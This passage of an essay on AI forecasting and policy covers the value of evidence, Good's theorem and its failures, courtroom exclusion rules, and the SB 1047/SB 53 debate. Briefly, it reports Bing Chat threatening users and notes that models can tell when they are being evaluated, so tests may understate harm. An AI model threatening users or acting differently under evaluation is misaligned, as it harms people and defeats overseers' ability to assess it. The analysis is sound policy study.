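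One person replied that it is normal to change your mind because of other people's arguments, and that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models were good evidence anyway. Another pointed out that people hold most beliefs this way, usually without trouble. Benson-Tilsen answered that experience corrects people in everyday matters, as when someone leaves wet clothes in a heap and finds mould. Nobody gets such correction about the date of AGI until it is too late to matter. Deference also makes the number of people who agree a poor guide to how much evidence there is. If fifty funders all rely on the same two forecasters, their agreement reflects at most two separate opinions.

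Ord agrees that the field should not settle on one date, but he doesn't think early dates are unfounded. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Even Kokotajlo, well known for early forecasts, has a wide spread. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo sees a 28% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later.

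Ord therefore thinks the field undervalues work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as starting an organisation or training students. He thinks a book takes about five years to have its effect, and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about 20%. He still wants governments and universities, which have done little so far, to prepare more for an early arrival.

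Others think early dates deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them. One commenter, who gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, argued that fewer people are working on the problem now, that it is easier to plan for a world much like today's, and that early arrival is more dangerous, so good work matters more. In this view, work aimed at early dates also remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI arrives early. Another commenter thought the field was hedging badly even against early dates, because it puts too much effort into making AI safe and too little into gaining time.

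A simple model shows how these considerations combine. Suppose 100 researchers split up between work that is useful only if AI comes early and work that is useful only if it comes late. Suppose also that the value of each kind of work grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing it, so each additional researcher adds less than the one before. The best split gives each kind of work a share proportional to the probability of its case multiplied by how much work matters in that case. If AI has a 20% chance of coming early and work matters equally in both cases, 20 researchers should prepare for the early case. If work matters three times as much in the early case, about 43 should.

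Here weak evidence should nearly always have some effect, unlike in the choice of whether to adopt a measure. If an on-trend release raises the chance of an early date from 20% to 23%, the best number rises from 43 to 47. All 100 researchers should switch only if the early date is practically certain, but they all tend to switch when each consults the same forecast and decides separately which kind of work is more valuable.

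## When evidence may be left out of a decision

A funder who splits researchers between early and late dates should nearly always give new evidence some weight, however weak it is. Courts and scientific journals often give relevant evidence no weight. A judge may keep a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury, even if people with convictions are more likely to have committed the crime. Screening out means leaving evidence out of a decision in this way because it fails a stated standard. The jury may lose useful information as a result, whereas evidence that is screened off can be ignored without losing information because a known fact has already made it uninformative.

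### The case for using all the evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that anyone who applies probabilities to a real question must use all the relevant evidence they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces this "requirement of total evidence" to his 1950 book on probability. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, discusses the standard example of what goes wrong without it. Suppose Jones is between 50 and 60, and 75% of people in that group live at least another fifteen years. He is also between 55 and 65, and 65% of people in that group live that long. Both figures are correct, but neither is the right one to use for Jones, because the two facts together put him between 55 and 60.

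Suppes doubted that we need a separate requirement to use all the available evidence. People forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their evidence, and deductive logic has no such rule. He thought the puzzle behind the requirement came from mixing up the probabilities that hold before someone learns a fact with those that hold afterwards.

This doesn't explain why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised the question in 1957, using the example of a horse called Eclipse. One probability of its winning is based only on the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another is based on everything we know about the race. Each is correct relative to its own evidence, so why should we use the second when we bet?

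In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person who can observe something for free before making a choice never expects to do worse by observing it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes several forerunners of this proof, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The idea of the proof takes three steps:

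1. Without looking, you would choose some act, such as not paying for a safety measure.
2. If you look first, you can choose the best act for whatever result you see. Your original act is still available, so the best act is at least as good as that one, whatever the result.
3. Averaged over the possible results, your original act is worth exactly what it was worth before you looked. Choosing the best act each time is therefore worth at least as much on average.

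In symbols, write f(j, k) for the contribution that act j makes to expected value through result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left side, we choose the best act for each result and then add up, while on the right side we choose one act for all results. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares this to taxes. A government that wants to maximise total income can do at least as well by giving each US state the tax system that suits it best as by using one system for all fifty.

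The measure in the previous section cost 1 and halved the risk of a loss of 200, so it was worth taking above a probability of 1%. Suppose a planner puts the probability of the loss at 0.5% and so would do nothing. A free test has a 60% chance of a pass if the loss is coming and 5% if it isn't. A pass raises the probability to 5.7%, and the planner takes the measure. A fail lowers it to 0.2%, and the planner still does nothing. Taking the test first is worth about 0.25 more on average than not taking it. Now suppose the planner learned only that a new model was on trend, which has a 90% chance if the loss is coming and 75% if it isn't. The probability would rise to 0.6%, and the planner would still do nothing, so the news would neither help nor harm this decision.

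Good also considered evidence a person already has. He argued that looking it up is an observation, so the theorem covers it as long as looking it up takes almost no time, effort or money. On this view, a planner who has the scaling record on file should consult it.

### Where the theorem fails

Good's proof assumes that the evidence is free, that the decision-maker understands how it was produced and draws the right conclusions from it, and that looking at it doesn't change what other people do. Each of these assumptions can fail for evidence about AI.

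The simplest reason to leave evidence out is that gathering or studying it can take more time or money than it is worth. In the example, the test is worth at most 0.25 to the planner. AISI took five months to build its hardest cyber range, and the laboratory trial with novices needed 153 people for eight weeks. An official who has to study every benchmark result also has less time for the few that could change a decision.

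Selective reporting is a more common problem. Suppose a company gives its model ten independent tests like the one above and announces that the model passed a test, without saying how many it took. A reader who takes this at face value will use a likelihood ratio of 12 and raise the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to 75%. But even a model without the ability has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests by luck, so the right ratio is about 2.5 and the right probability is 38%.

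A planner who makes this mistake can end up worse off than one who never reads the announcements. Suppose the planner first puts the risk at 0.3%, where doing nothing is best. The company will have a pass to announce about 40% of the time. The planner will then think the risk is 3.5% and adopt the measure, when the risk is really 0.74% and the measure loses 0.26 on average. A planner who knew how the company chose what to publish would work out 0.74%, do nothing and lose nothing. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos that traces failures of the theorem to habits such as taking signals at face value, forgetfulness and wishful thinking.

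Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample involves someone with none of those habits. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and a person who glances at it can tell where it points only to within one step. The person can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, the person should take neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the person bets on even and loses. A glance leads to a losing bet wherever the hand is, so the person should refuse to look. Some philosophers think we can always tell what our evidence is, and so deny that anyone's evidence could work this way. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, whereas Good's theorem is supposed to be a platitude.

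Forecasters can make a similar mistake with the scaling record. Someone who treats ten related model releases as independent will raise their estimate from 20% to 61%, when the evidence may justify no more than 28%. If they can't work out how closely the releases are related, they can do better by ignoring all but the first, a crude rule that takes them to 23%. The theorem also doesn't carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a risk of "somewhere between 0.38% and 3%". Bradley and Steele show this in *Can free evidence be bad?* for the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose.

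Finally, evidence can leave a decision-maker worse off when other people react to their having it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne. Neither player knows which of two states the world is in. The second player chooses a safe option, the first player cooperates, and each gets 2. Now suppose the second player learns the state for free and the first player knows this. The second player will be tempted by an option that gives them 3 in that state and leaves a cooperating partner with nothing. The first player anticipates this and moves defensively, so the second player gets at most 1.5 and is worse off for having free, accurate information. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that guarantees about the value of information fail when the decision-maker's actions change the probabilities of the states, as happens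 in many games.

Regulators play a game like this with developers. If a benchmark score triggers restrictions, developers have a reason to train, test or report differently. Lawyers already warn engineers that a note about a danger can help the other side in a lawsuit. Such documents are good evidence, but companies write fewer of them because courts use them.

### How courts and scientists keep evidence out

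The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* notes that legal systems differ widely in how they handle proof. In US federal courts, Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence treats evidence as relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Any likelihood ratio other than 1 meets this test, so even an on-trend release with a ratio of 1.2 would be relevant.

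Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by dangers such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury, wasting time or needlessly repeating what other evidence has shown. Most of these are also ways in which Good's theorem fails. For example, a gruesome photograph may be slight evidence that the defendant did it, but jurors may react as if it were strong. Because the dangers must substantially outweigh the evidence's value, the judge should let it in when the balance is close.

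Expert testimony must also meet Rule 702. The side that calls the expert has to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. A judge may exclude a famous expert's strong opinion if no one can examine the method behind it.

In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why rules that exclude evidence can make sense. Suppose your friend the police commissioner tells you in confidence that a man named Wulky Wilkinsen runs organised crime in your city. You would be foolish to insult Wilkinsen after hearing this, so the statement is strong evidence. Yudkowsky calls anything that should change what you believe rational evidence. But no court should imprison Wilkinsen on the commissioner's word. If that were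 enough, the power would attract corruption, real bosses would hide better, and the police would lock up more and more innocent people. One reader added that the private remark is more believable because it has no legal force, so the commissioner gains nothing by lying.

Scientific evidence has to meet a different standard. For Yudkowsky, scientific knowledge is public knowledge that other people can reproduce. His statement that he was wearing white socks didn't qualify, because nobody else could run an experiment to verify it, though readers had good reason to believe it and he could have testified to it in court. He treats such standards as practical choices open to argument, like the convention of publishing results with a p-value below 0.05.

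An official can believe something and still be right not to base a regulation on it. For example, a private warning from a company's engineer may be a poor basis for a ban but still a very good reason to order a test.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Several of the state's members of Congress opposed it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, saying that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

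Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar for evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence isn't a fair sample. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on what had caused it. Researchers study harms less when they are hard to measure, and there is no data on harms that haven't happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If the chance of disaster on each flight had been 10%, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine safe flights in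 a row, so those flights were weak evidence of safety.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". They point out that five of the *Path* article's seventeen authors had business affiliations it didn't disclose. Those affiliations are a good reason to check the article's arguments carefully, but the comparison with tobacco doesn't show whether the evidence about AI was thin in 2024, as it was on mass casualties.

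In their best argument, Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Process rules produce evidence, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them, even though it can also be a reason to postpone substantive rules. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, EU law fully met nine of the fifteen and the United States met one.

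The decision threshold from the previous section supports Casper and colleagues, since a measure that imposes little burden is worth taking even when harm is unlikely. But they are too quick to call the downside of registration "practically negligible". The voluntary US framework of 2026 also began as a process for testing models, and several critics now describe the result as a licensing system. Casper and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by saying that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is true of a public process, but the American criteria are secret, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded policymakers.

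After his veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Bommasani, the first author of the *Path* article, was one of its two lead writers. The report accepts observed harm, simulations, tests in which experts attack a system, and comparisons with other industries as evidence. It argues that we don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. Because the scientific foundations are immature, it recommends policies that generate evidence, such as transparency requirements, access for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Casper and colleagues recommend many of the same policies, so the two sides mostly disagree about when to adopt substantive limits.

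Bommasani and colleagues also record how quickly the evidence changed in the nine months after the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the bill's original computation threshold would have excluded them. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

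The California study takes its central problem, the "evidence dilemma", from the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capability may leave society unprepared or make it too late to respond. Rules that generate evidence make the dilemma less severe because governments learn while they wait, but they don't remove it, since a danger can still arrive before the test results do.

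### Five tests for scaling evidence

Five questions cover most of the good reasons for leaving a piece of scaling evidence out of a decision:

1. Does it separate the rival hypotheses?
2. Have we counted it already?
3. Does something else we know screen it off?
4. Did somebody select what we see?
5. Can the people bound by the decision check it?

If evidence fits every hypothesis equally well, repeats something we have already counted, or is screened off by something we already know, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and leaving it out barely changes the conclusion. If somebody selected the evidence, we have to recalculate the ratio to account for that, and if we don't know how they selected it, we may do better to leave it out. Evidence that outsiders can't check can be strong and should change what people believe, but it is a bad basis for a rule that binds them.

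| Evidence | Separates the rivals? | Already counted? | Screened off? | Selected? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own benchmark score | Barely | Mostly | For hacking, yes | Yes | If outsiders can rerun it |
| OpenAI's loss curve | On whether pretraining has stalled | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No |
| AISI's Zero Energy test | Yes | Not the first pass | No | Little sign of it | Partly |
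| An expert's stated probability | Depends on the expert's record | Largely | Unless the expert has private information | Often | No |
| Reports in 2024 that scaling had stalled | Barely | Several concern one model | By later scores | Probably | No |

OpenAI's own launch announcement in July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), claimed state-of-the-art results in coding, knowledge work, cybersecurity and science. Companies generally launch a flagship model when they can make such a claim, whether or not their methods will ever produce a dangerous one. On cybersecurity we also have better evidence, since AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, never completed Zero Energy.

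Outsiders can rerun public benchmarks, which removes most of the worry about selection. Rerunning them also shows how little some new records improve on the old ones. Epoch AI put GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 on its index, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2. The next record holder, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7. These ranges overlap so much that the second model may not have been better.

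The loss figures that OpenAI published in November are good evidence that pretraining had not run out of room for improvement, since loss would not otherwise have fallen so steeply in 2026. They are much weaker evidence about any particular danger, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Most of the points on the curve also belong to models whose abilities forecasters had already seen, so only the newest points add much.

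Selection is harder to judge. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that AI companies normally treat such figures as trade secrets and that other companies' figures aren't available. We therefore see one curve, from a company that chose to publish it. OpenAI says publishing gave its competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. A statement that puts the speaker at a disadvantage is more believable, but an impressive curve is also good advertising for the company.

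Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because the test text is the company's own code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers different companies' scores not directly comparable. These problems matter most for the proposal to base limits on loss. A developer close to the limit could avoid it by measuring its model on harder text, or by putting its computation into reinforcement learning instead of lowering the loss, as OpenAI did with o3. A limit would need a shared test text, held by someone other than the developers, and a second measure to cover reinforcement learning.

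**An independent hacking test.** Zero Energy does best on the five tests. Under the assumptions used earlier, a pass is 3 to 12 times more likely if present methods lead to dangerous capability than if they don't. The passes contradicted AISI's own forecast, and AISI also reported the model that failed, so selective reporting is unlikely. The second pass adds little, because both models came from OpenAI within a few months of each other. Developers can't check everything AISI did, but Irregular's separate tests support its results. However, Bommasani and colleagues note that models can often tell when they are being evaluated, so a test may understate the harm a model could do in the real world.

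An evaluator's independence isn't enough to settle whether its evidence should count in a decision. METR is a nonprofit funded mainly by philanthropies, though The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that it gets free computing credits from the major AI companies and that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's time horizons. METR's good faith doesn't answer Witkin's objection that few of its tasks punish mistakes and none involve working with other agents.

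Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions in its study of research at the company, so the public can't fully check them. Forecasters should still count those conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump with no change in the rate of progress, but the unreleased models rule this out. A forecaster who accepted only checkable evidence would have missed that. Before a government bases a binding limit on METR's conclusions, though, someone who answers to the public should see the redacted parts.

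An expert's stated probability often already takes the scaling trend into account. Suppose a forecaster raises their probability of dangerous capabilities from 20% to 23% after an on-trend release, then hears that a respected researcher has become more worried because of the same release. Raising the estimate again would count the release twice. The researcher's opinion adds something only if it reflects private information or better judgement. Someone who works at an AI company may well have private information, but an outsider can't tell how much of their estimate is based on it.

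A record of past forecasts helps a little. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, against METR's estimate of about 2. These forecasts were too low, which is a reason to take such people's present worries about speed more seriously. It is much less reason to trust an estimated probability of catastrophe. Under a standard like Rule 702, an expert could explain what Zero Energy measured and how, but would struggle to show that a 10% chance of extinction came from a reliable method.

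### The same tests for signs of a slowdown

Evidence that progress is ending has to meet the same standards. The press reports of disappointing training runs in late 2024 relied largely on unnamed people inside the companies, and unhappy employees may be more likely to talk to reporters. OpenAI released its disappointing model, code-named Orion, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Treating the autumn reports about Orion and the cool reception of GPT-4.5 as two signs of a slowdown therefore counts the same model twice.

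OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. This was weak evidence of a slowdown, though it seemed conclusive at the time, because OpenAI's limited supply of chips made a smaller model likely whether or not more pretraining still improved models. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025, and he estimated that pretraining a model with 100 times the computation of GPT-4 would have taken about 800,000 chips running for months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments. An on-trend release is weak evidence of danger for a similar reason, since it is likely whether or not danger follows. The later rise in scores made the question of an overall stall moot.

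Noise also weakens evidence equally on both sides. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so imprecise that Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. A slightly lower score for the next model would have been an equally poor reason to announce a slowdown.

Some reassuring evidence passes the tests. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with language models did no better than novices without them. The trial distinguished well between the rival hypotheses, and its organisers had collected forecasts before anyone knew the result. Any decision about biological risk should consider it, with the caveat that the models it tested are now more than a year old.

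The loss curve will be a harder case if it flattens, because OpenAI expects small reductions near the floor to bring larger jumps in ability. OpenAI may be right, but a regulator who is alarmed by both a steep fall and a flat curve is reasoning like the witchcraft courts, since no result could be reassuring. To avoid this, the regulator would have to say before the next figures come out what loss, or what rate of change, would be a reason to relax.
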